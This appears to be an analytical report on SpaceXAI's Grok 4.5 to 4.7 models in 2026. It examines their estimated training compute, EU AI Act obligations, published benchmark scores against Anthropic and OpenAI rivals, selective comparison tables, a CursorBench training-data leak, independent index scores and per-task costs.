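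This would not make SpaceXAI unusual. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because the company was getting more from post-training (fine-tuning and RL) and was under market pressure to release quickly. It expected OpenAI to go back to using more computation for its next flagship model.

Solid figures are scarce for the leading models of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish them. Epoch AI sometimes infers computation from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but not for reasoning models, which now include nearly all the best systems. Microsoft has disclosed that it pretrained the base of MAI-Thinking-1, which has 35 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Informal guesses for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, based on the memory and speed of the available chips,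 come to a little over 10²⁷ FLOP, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of this.

The size of each company's fleet shows whether such numbers are possible. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column is a calculation of how much computation each lab could do in 90 days with a fifth of its computers at 35% utilization.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | A fifth of the fleet for 90 days |
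|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

OpenAI could therefore have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP early in 2026 without much disruption, and Anthropic could have done so with about a third of its fleet. SpaceXAI would have needed three-fifths of its fleet. At 11% utilization, SpaceXAI's figure in the last column drops to 1.0 × 10²⁶, a sixth of Anthropic's. Epoch AI's ranges are wide for all the labs except SpaceXAI, whose fleet is easier to count, and every company has added computers since. But while it was pretraining Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI was probably behind its main rivals both in the number of chips and in how much computation it got from each.

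### Why a site's capacity is not one model's computation

All of these training runs were small relative to the capacity of Colossus 2. In June the site could perform 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second by Epoch AI's estimate, or half that in 16-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit rate and 35% utilization, the whole site would do 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, enough for about 14 runs the size of the 7.1 × 10²⁵ estimate for Grok 4.5. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Colossus 2 to more than double that figure of 20 runs a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the June site could already have done about 47 such runs a month.

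Companies use only part of their computing capacity to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that divided its computing in these proportions would put less than a quarter of its capacity into final training runs. Engineers use the experiments to find out which data and settings work before they commit to a long run, but the experiments don't belong in the FLOP total of any one model.

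There is also a limit to how much computing power a company can sensibly put into one run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Epoch AI researcher You as saying that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up about half of its chips for three months on one model. SpaceXAI has more freedom because it has fewer users to serve than OpenAI, but it also rents computing capacity to tenants.

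Those tenants make it easy to count the same chips twice. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI trained the model on the same capacity it was leasing to Anthropic and Google. This can only be true if the training and the leases covered different months or different parts of the sites, since Google's lease did not start until October. Cursor also used Colossus 2 to refine its Composer model, and *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that it did so through reinforcement learning. Multiplying the site's speed by the length of Grok 4.5's training would therefore count Composer's computation as Grok's.

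### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and it classes such a model as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can contest this classification, but it bears the burden of proof.

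The classification gives the developer duties beyond the documentation required for every general-purpose model. The developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model against theft and tampering.

Grok 4.5 is very probably over the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. In the first example, pretraining comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is only slightly above the threshold, and halving either the active parameters or the tokens would bring it below. But the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SpaceXAI did a lot of both. The processor method gives more than 10²⁵ even with the lowest value for every input.

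In 2025, Epoch AI interpreted the rules as not covering fine-tuned versions of a model separately unless they significantly change the original's risk. SpaceXAI reported Grok 4.6 by updating the form for Grok 4.5, which fits that interpretation. Grok 4.7 has a new base model, so its computation has to be counted from zero. It has 2.1 trillion parameters, so its training would have used less than 10²⁵ FLOP only if an unusually small share of them were active or it was trained on very little data.

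## How did the published scores compare with rivals at each release?

By SpaceXAI's own figures, Grok trailed at least one Anthropic model on most coding tests at all three releases from July to September, but led on legal work each time. Its gap to the best listed rival on the coding test DeepSWE 1.1 shrank from 17 points in July to about 2 in September, but Grok 4.7 was still 20 points behind on multi-hour command-line tasks.

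SpaceXAI publishes these comparisons in its launch announcements and model cards. Outside firms, often the ones that built the tests, produced many of the scores. The scores depend heavily on the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task, and on reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning the model does before it acts. SpaceXAI usually lists Grok at "high" effort and its rivals at "max", which if anything favors the rivals.

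### Grok 4.5 against Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5

The main rivals in July were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI gives these scores in the Grok 4.5 card:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 80.4% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 64.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53.0% | 70.0% | 59.0% | 67.0% |
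| APEX-SWE | 51.2% | 54.8% | 47.3% | 40.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 84.3% | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| SWE-Marathon | 29.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1535 | 1760 | 1600 | 1493 |

In SWE-Bench Pro, the model must fix a hard problem that spans several files of a real codebase, and the fix must pass the tests. DeepSWE tasks have a similar form, but its makers chose ones whose answers are unlikely to be in any model's training data. APEX-SWE covers connecting software systems and diagnosing failures from their logs. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line work, such as administering a server. A SWE-Marathon task can take hours and millions of tokens.

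GDPval-AA is the only test of office work in the table. Models produce the kinds of documents and analyses that professionals are paid for, and graders compare the results in pairs. The score is an Elo rating, as in chess, so it measures a model only relative to the other models in the comparison.

Fable 5 beat Grok 4.5 on six of the seven tests. Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on four tests and lost on three, and it had the same record against GPT-5.5. These results fit SpaceXAI's modest claim at launch, reported by Axios, that Grok 4.5 beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models but not their largest and latest.

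The comparison on SWE-Bench Pro may be slightly unfair to Grok. SpaceXAI ran Grok on that test with controls against reward hacking. Cursor says the rivals' scores on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench are self-reported. If the other developers used weaker controls, their scores would be somewhat too high, though probably not by enough to account for Fable 5's 16-point lead.

GPT-5.5 was a reasonable choice of rival for the launch on 8 July. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in late June but had limited access at the Trump administration's request. By 14 July, when SpaceXAI issued the card, the choice had become more selective. The card includes GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, on APEX-SWE, where Sol scored only 39.7%, and on GDPval-AA, where Sol's 1743 was far above Grok's 1535. The card has no GPT-5.6 score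 for SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench.

Grok 4.5 did well in engineering outside software. On 3DCodeBench, which tests writing code that builds 3D objects, it scored 49.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 (47.0%) and Fable 5 (43.7%). On a test of computer-aided design, the three models scored within half a point of each other. In its launch announcement, SpaceXAI also claimed first place on the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers.

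### Grok 4.6 and the missing Opus 5

Five weeks later the field was stronger. Anthropic had released Opus 5, and SpaceXAI also included Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. SpaceXAI gives these figures in the Grok 4.6 card, with Grok at high effort:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| APEX-SWE | 56.4% | 63.7% | 58.8% | 45.8% | 48.0% |
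| FrontierCode 1.1 | 61.3% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 60.6% | — |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 31.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 48.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 26.0% | 43.5% | 34.1% | 34.6% | — |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1753 | 1849 | 1741 | 1728 | 1682 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1577 | 1715 | 1574 | 1502 | 1541 |
| APEX-Agents | 57.5% | 60.6% | 59.2% | 56.7% | 55.4% |
| OfficeQA Pro | 63.2% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 60.2% | — |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 2.5% | — |
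| EEBench | 53.0% | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 38.3% |
| 3DCodeBench | 54.0% | 49.9% | 43.7% | — | — |

The first five rows are coding tests. Grok 4.6 came third on two of them and last on the other three. In FrontierCode, a test from the AI company Cognition, graders judge whether the maintainers of an open-source project would accept the model's code, so style and staying within the scope of the request count as well as correctness.

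Grok's office results were much better, and Grok 4.6 placed in the top three on every office and legal test. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that take professionals several weeks, APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and OfficeQA Pro consists of questions about workplace documents.

Grok 4.6's second place on GDPval-AA is uncertain. It scored 96 points below Opus 5 and 12 points above Fable 5. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Opus 5's work to Grok's about 63% of the time, and Grok's to Fable 5's less than 52% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, reported that Grok 4.6's confidence interval overlapped those of Fable 5 and Qwen3.8 Max, an Alibaba model that SpaceXAI left out of its card.

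Grok's most consistent win is on Harvey's test, in which a model completes legal assignments using a client's files. Experts have written a checklist for each assignment, and the model passes only if it meets every item. If a checklist has 30 items, a model that meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 21% of assignments (0.95³⁰), while a model that meets each one 90% of the time would pass only about 4%. Grok's score of 15.8%, more than six times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, could therefore come from a fairly small difference in the quality of the work. Every model fails at least five assignments in six. Vals AI, an independent testing firm, ran this version of the test with the same tools for every model, so Grok's lead doesn't depend on a more favorable setup.

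Grok also led on two of SpaceXAI's three internal tests of AI development. It scored 61.1% against 52.6% for Opus 5 on tasks typical of SpaceXAI engineers' daily work, and 46.9% against 43.0% on changes to the software that serves Grok. Outsiders can't check these tests, and the first has only 29 tasks. Opus 5 clearly led on the third test, writing faster GPU programs, with 48.1% against 37.2%, even though SpaceXAI had trained Grok 4.6 specifically for that kind of work.

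The launch page gave a more flattering picture. The table in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) compares the model with only two rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Apart from a composite index, it covers nine tests, and Grok 4.6 had the best score on three of them: GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase and Harvey's legal test. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that Grok beat Fable 5 on three of nine. If the table had included Opus 5, Grok 4.6 would have led only on the legal test. SpaceXAI had most of the Opus 5 scores, because it published them in the card. The launch table also gives Fable 5 63.6% on FrontierCode, which is Opus 5's score in the card, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

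### Rankings that did not hold

SpaceXAI's July launch page included two DeepSWE results for Grok 4.5, one 6 points above Opus 4.8 and the other 6 points below it. For version 1.0 of the test, Artificial Analysis ran each model in its own developer's harness. For version 1.1, Datacurve, which makes the test, ran the models in mini-swe-agent, a simple open-source harness.

Grok 4.5 probably dropped 9 points on version 1.1 mainly because it relied more on the tools SpaceXAI had trained it with. The updated tasks seem to matter less, since Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all gained about 3 or 4 points. handyai, in *Model Drop*, calls the 1.1 result the neutral one, which is fair for judging the model by itself. The 1.0 result is more relevant to a programmer who will only use Grok in SpaceXAI's or Cursor's software.

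SpaceXAI seems to have fixed much of this weakness in the next release. Grok 4.6 scored 65.9% in mini-swe-agent, and Grok 4.5 scored 54% in the same August comparison. Grok 4.6's fine-tuning examples came from several harnesses, which probably helped, but its longer training may have raised the score in any harness.

The reversal on SWE-Marathon was larger. In the July card, SpaceXAI called Grok 4.5 "exceptionally capable in solving long-horizon engineering tasks" because it scored 29.0%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 26.0%. In August, on version 1.1 of the benchmark, Grok 4.5 scored 29.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.8%. Fable 5 rose from 24.0% to 45.0%, and the new Grok 4.6 scored 31.9%.

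Chance could explain the July lead but not the August gap. Every August score is a multiple of 0.625 points after rounding, which suggests that each model made 160 graded attempts. With that many attempts, a score near 29% has a standard error of about 3.6 points:

√(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 160) ≈ 0.036

If the July test was about the same size, a 3-point lead was weak evidence that the leading model was better. A 19-point gap is more than three times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, although repeated attempts at the same tasks make the real uncertainty somewhat larger.

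Something about the test must therefore have changed for Grok's rivals. In August, Abundant AI, the company behind SWE-Marathon, ran every model in its own developer's harness. SpaceXAI doesn't say which harness was used for the July scores. If all the models shared one, switching to the developers' own harnesses could have helped the Claude models a lot. New tasks or corrected graders could have had the same effect. SpaceXAI published the August scores without mentioning that its July lead had disappeared.

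Smaller shifts are common. Between the two cards, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 39.7% to 45.8% on APEX-SWE at the same effort level, while GPT-5.5 fell from 40.8% to 37.0%. Mercor, which created the test, ran it both times. Differences of less than about 5 points on that test are not reliable, including the gap between Grok 4.6 and Fable 5.

At least one July result was almost certainly a clerical error. On DeepSearchQA, a test of multi-step research, SpaceXAI listed 40.7% for Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok 4.5. The same scores appear on the card for RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases. In August, SpaceXAI listed DeepSearchQA scores of 84.8% for Opus 4.8 and 85.3% for Grok 4.5, which put Grok slightly ahead. The newer Grok 4.6 did worse at this kind of research, scoring 81.6%. It also made unsupported statements more often than Grok 4.5 in SpaceXAI's own factuality test (1.7% versus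 0.98%).

### The special case of CursorBench

CursorBench tests coding agents on vague requests that involve several files. Cursor takes the tasks from real sessions in its editor, according to Epoch AI, and it runs the test and publishes the leaderboard. SpaceX, which develops Grok, now owns Cursor.

Cursor left CursorBench out of the Grok 4.5 launch because it had accidentally included an earlier copy of its own codebase in the training data, which gave Grok an advantage of unknown size on the test. Cursor repeats this warning below the CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard and says that it removed the data "for future models".

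Grok 4.6 may still have benefited from the leak, because SpaceXAI's European disclosure form lists it as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5. Removing the code from later training data doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. Grok 4.6 would be unaffected only if the code had entered training at a late stage that the engineers then redid from an earlier copy of the model. Neither company has said when the code entered.

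Grok 4.6 took first place on CursorBench 3.2 by 0.3 percentage points, so even a tiny benefit from the leaked code would be enough to explain the win. At extra high effort it scored 70.8%, ahead of Fable 5 at 70.5% and Opus 5 at 70.0%, in the standings that Musk promoted and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reproduced. At high effort, the setting SpaceXAI uses for most of its other comparisons, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% and came third.

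Cursor has since replaced the test with version 4.0, which has longer tasks. The new test and Grok 4.7's new base model make the next comparison cleaner, but Grok may keep some of its advantage. SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 supplemental training on Cursor's workflow data, and probably did the same for Grok 4.7. The test tasks come from the same kind of sessions as that data.

### Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra

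Before the September release, Cognition judged that Grok 4.6 had passed GPT-5.6 Sol but was slightly behind Opus 5 and Fable 5. Musk replied that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models, as The Standard reported. The table that SpaceXAI published with the model on 21 September does not bear this out:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
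| DeepSWE 1.1 | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 | 1657 | 1546 | 1487 | 1678 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| EEBench | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 leads on two of the seven tests, one of legal work and EEBench, in which models design circuits and other electronic hardware. It is last of the three current models on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical reasoning. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench is negligible. SpaceXAI gives Grok's score on that test as 37.6% instead of 38.0% in a copy of the table on Cursor's website.

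Some of the improvement over Grok 4.6 comes from the effort setting. SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.7 at extra high effort with Grok 4.6 at high effort, except on DeepSWE. On EEBench, the gain is 11 points in this comparison but 4 points at equal effort, because the August card lists Grok 4.6 at 60.0% with extra high effort. On CursorBench 4.0, Cursor lists Grok 4.7 at 43.9% with high effort, which reduces the gain from 5.9 points to 3.5.

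The main table does not include GPT-6 Astra, although Astra was already out when Grok 4.7 launched. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, calls it OpenAI's latest model, and SpaceXAI included it in three separate charts, for GDPval, AA-Briefcase and EEBench.

Astra's absence from the table changes the winner of at least one row, because Deutscher reports that Grok 4.7 scored below Astra on EEBench. That leaves Harvey's test as the only one in the table on which Grok may have been ahead of every major rival, and SpaceXAI gives no Astra score for it. Astra wasn't stronger on every test, though. It scored 1542 on GDPval, below both Grok 4.7, which scored 1695, and Grok 4.6.

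The omission matters most for coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in software engineering, but SpaceXAI published no coding score for it. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how Grok did against OpenAI's previous generation. Access may be part of the reason, since OpenAI's dispute with Cursor over its new owner, which IDC (2026) was already discussing in early September, could explain the missing CursorBench score. The dispute is a less likely reason for the missing DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench scores, because outside firms had run those benchmarks for SpaceXAI's earlier comparisons.

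Opus 5 is also missing from the table, although SpaceXAI included it in a chart of CursorBench scores. Opus 5 scored 74.0% on DeepSWE in August, which would have put it first on that benchmark.

Newer models soon pushed Grok 4.7 down Cursor's leaderboard. In one later version, it ranks 19th at extra high effort. That rank overstates how far it fell, because most models appear several times, once for each effort level. But Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scored 44.3% at extra high effort, slightly above Grok 4.7 at high effort.

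### Did the gap narrow?

SpaceXAI used several tests more than once. The table below shows how far Grok led or trailed the best rival in its main comparison for each release. Differences are in percentage points, except for GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, which use Elo points. The Grok 4.6 results are for high effort.

| Test | July: Grok 4.5 | August: Grok 4.6 | September: Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
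| DeepSWE 1.1 | −17.0 (Fable 5) | −8.1 (Opus 5) | −1.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| APEX-SWE | −3.6 (Fable 5) | −7.3 (Opus 5) | — |
| SWE-Marathon | +3.0 (Opus 4.8) | −18.1 (Opus 5), new version | — |
| Terminal-Bench | −1.0 (Fable 5) | −17.5 (Opus 5), new version | −19.9 (Fable 5.1), new version |
| GDPval-AA | −225 (Fable 5) | −96 (Opus 5) | −40 (Fable 5.1) |
| AA-Briefcase | — | −138 (Opus 5) | −21 (Fable 5.1), new version |
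| Harvey | first, no scores given | +4.1 (Opus 5) | +12.9 (Fable 5.1) |
| EEBench | — | −8.6 (Opus 5) | +7.6 (Fable 5.1), but behind Astra |

DeepSWE provides the best evidence that SpaceXAI was catching up, because the test version stayed the same and Datacurve ran the models. In September, Grok 4.7 was only 3 points behind Opus 5's August score. It slightly exceeded the 70.0% that Fable 5 had in early July, so SpaceXAI was roughly two and a half months behind Anthropic on this test.

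Progress on office work is probably real too, but the September figures exaggerate it because they leave out Opus 5, which had led both tests in August. The GDPval ratings can't be compared from month to month. Grok 4.6 had 1753 points in August and 1605 in September, although the model was the same, so Artificial Analysis must have changed the pool of models, the graders or something else about the test.

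Most of the gap that makes Grok appear to be falling behind on Terminal-Bench already existed in July. Version 2.1 had become too easy to separate the leading models. Grok 4.5 trailed Fable 5 by one point on that version but by 18 points on version 3.0, scoring 15.7% to Fable 5's 34.1%. Grok 4.6 cut the gap to 8 points, but the new Fable 5.1 and a harder version of the test widened it again.

Grok's improvement is easier to see against GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not change. On GDPval-AA, Grok went from 208 points behind in July to 25 ahead in August. On DeepSWE, it cut its deficit from 7 points in August to less than 2 in September, and on Terminal-Bench it went from 9 points behind to level. SpaceXAI was improving quickly, but the best models kept improving too. On APEX-SWE, Grok gained 5 points between July and August but ended up further from first place because Opus 5 had been released.

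Big Hat Group noted on 29 November that Grok 4.8 had no public benchmark result, and Schock found none a week later. Schock reports that Musk, when asked how Grok 4.8 compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece.

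## What do independent tests and costs show?

In independent tests, Grok came closest to the lead in August 2026, when Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's best released model. By early December, SpaceXAI's best generally available model was about four to five months behind the leaders. Grok's tokens are still cheap, but newer versions use many more of them, so the saving per task is smaller than the saving per token and sometimes disappears.

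### How the indexes work

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests that the firm Artificial Analysis runs itself, under the same conditions for every model. In version 5, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score.

Grok 4.6 scores 31 out of 100 on this version at extra high effort. The test results in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* reproduce that total:

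| Test | What the model does | Weight | Grok 4.6 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects | 15 | 51.9% | 7.8 |
| AutomationBench | work across business apps | 5 | 67.0% | 3.4 |
| GDP.pdf | questions on long documents | 5 | 17.2% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCode | changes to open-source code | 15 | 19.8% | 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 10 | 17.2% | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work on the command line | 15 | 2.9% | 0.4 |
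| CritPt | research-level physics | 10 | 40.0% | 4.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | factual questions | 10 | 46.2% | 4.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | the same questions | 5 | 60.3% | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | expert questions | 10 | 21.5% | 2.2 |

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which the firm converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Grok's rating of 1538 becomes 51.9%.

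Grok 4.6 earns almost half the available points for knowledge work, but less than a fifth for coding and for science. The weights given to these categories depend on a judgment about what matters, so a law firm and a physics lab could reasonably rank the same models differently.

Epoch AI takes another approach in its Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks, even if no model took all of them. A statistical model assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then looks for the values that best fit the known scores:

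expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks link the two, so Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmarks. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The beta version of Grok 4.3 scored 148.9, with a range of 146 to 155. That made it about as capable in April 2026 as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, came out a week after the Grok beta and scored about the same, at 149.7.

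LMArena ranks models by people's votes for the answers they prefer, but neither index uses such votes. People vote partly on style, and a quick comparison of two chat answers can't show much about how well a model handles a coding task that takes hours.

### Scores from March to September

Artificial Analysis changes its tests as models outgrow them. For version 4.0, released in January, it moved from knowledge tests that had become too easy to harder business tests, and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored only 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. A Grok score therefore means little without its version:

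| Model | At release | August, version 4.1.1 | September, version 4.3 | December, version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 48 | — | — | — |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 38 | 25 | — |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | 56 | 39 | — |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | 61 | 44 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 52 | 38 | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | — | 53 | — |

The release score for Grok 4.20 comes from gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026), and the one for Grok 4.3 comes from Artificial Analysis (2026). The August figures for Grok 4.3 and 4.5 follow from Artificial Analysis's report that Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3 and 5 points higher than Grok 4.5.

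The September column is the fairest measure of SpaceXAI's progress because it compares three Grok models on the same version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Grok 4.3* puts Grok 4.3 at 25. Grok 4.5 scored 14 points higher, and Grok 4.6 gained another 5, all in under four months. The larger gain came with the new 1.5T base model.

Grok 4.5 entered the index in fourth place on 8 July but had fallen to sixth or lower by 17 July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Kimi K3 at 57 and GPT-5.6 Terra at 55, all released within about a week of Grok 4.5. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also ranked above it.

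Grok 4.6 did better. When it launched in August, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, behind only Claude Opus 5 (63) and Fable 5 (62). Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX and Meta as back among the leading AI companies after a long time in the second tier.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lead. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Grok 4.6* reports that Astra scored 53 at maximum effort and 45 with reasoning switched off. Grok 4.6 scored 43 at medium effort and 44 at both high and extra high, so longer reasoning didn't help it much, and its best score was still a point below Astra's without reasoning.

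### The standing in December

In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. Grok 4.6 scored 31, well below the median of 43 for models in its price class, but SpaceXAI has a newer model.

Replacing some of Grok 4.6's results in the first table with Grok 4.7's adds about 3.6 points, which gives Grok 4.7 an estimated score of roughly 35 on version 5. SpaceXAI lists Grok 4.7 at 1657 on AA-Briefcase and 38.0% on Terminal-Bench. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports 47% accuracy and a 29% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The other tests carry 60% of the weight. If Grok 4.7 had gained 10 percentage points on each of them, it would reach about 40, still below Muse Wonder and far below Fable 5.2. The estimate mixes company and independent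 figures, and comparing it with the rivals' November scores assumes that those also used version 5.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a false answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Grok 4.7 missed 53% of the questions and gave a false answer to 29% of those, or about 15% of all questions. The same calculation gives about 21% for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI therefore seems to have made the model more cautious without making it much more knowledgeable.

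The lag in months is easier to interpret than the difference in points. Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI's best generally available model in early December, performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on several coding tests and somewhat worse than Opus 5 on DeepSWE. OpenAI released Sol widely around 9 July, and Anthropic released Opus 5 by 12 August, so Grok 4.7 was comparable to the leading models of four to five months earlier. In August the lag behind OpenAI had been about one month. It grew because SpaceXAI's rivals released new models in the autumn while Grok 4.8 was still in testing, so the longer lag isn't evidence that SpaceXAI's research got worse.

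Grok had a clearer lead over most Chinese open-weight models in the summer. On the August version, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both scored 53, compared with 61 for Grok 4.6. But Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" because it scored 52 with only 27 billion parameters. It scored 4 points lower than Grok 4.5 and is less than 2% of its size. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was slightly behind Grok 4.6 and cost the same per task.

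### What a task costs

SpaceXAI has charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for every version from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7. In September, SpaceXAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20, and Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50.

These prices all double for any request containing more than 200,000 tokens, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026). Keeping the processing in the United States costs 10% more. A fast variant, available only through Cursor and SpaceXAI's own coding tool, costs twice as much.

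SpaceXAI also raised its less advertised price for cached input, from $0.30 per million tokens for Grok 4.5 to $0.50 for Grok 4.6 and 4.7. Cached input is repeated text, which is cheaper than new text because the provider can store ("cache") its earlier work on it.

The cost of a task depends on all these rates and on how many tokens the model reads and writes. The totals and token counts below are September averages from Artificial Analysis. Its pages *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* and *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* give the figures for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. The middle columns use the standard output price to split each total.

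| Model and effort | Output tokens per task | Cost of output | Cost of input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 27,000 | $0.16 | $0.88 | $1.04 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 36,000 | $0.22 | $1.64 | $1.86 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 81,000 | $0.49 | $3.25 | $3.74 |

Grok 4.7 wrote more than twice as many tokens as Grok 4.6, but the additional output accounts for only $0.27 of the $1.88 cost increase, or somewhat more if many requests exceeded the 200,000-token threshold. Most of the money was spent on input, although Digital Matters attributes the higher cost to the additional output.

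Input costs so much because an agent rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose each step adds 4,000 tokens. Over 50 steps, the model reads 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 5.1 million tokens, which cost about $2.55 at the cached rate. Over 100 steps, it reads 20.2 million tokens. Every request in the second half exceeds 200,000 tokens, where the rate doubles, so the total is about $17.65, or about seven times the cost for twice as many steps. Grok 4.7 was trained to keep working and check its results, so it will run into these higher costs more often.

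Part of the increase comes from the effort setting. With both models at high effort, Grok 4.7 cost about 47% more per task than Grok 4.6, or roughly $2.73. The change in the cache price matters too. If nearly all of Grok 4.5's input was cached, the new rate alone would have raised the cost per task by up to $0.59, most of the $0.82 difference between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

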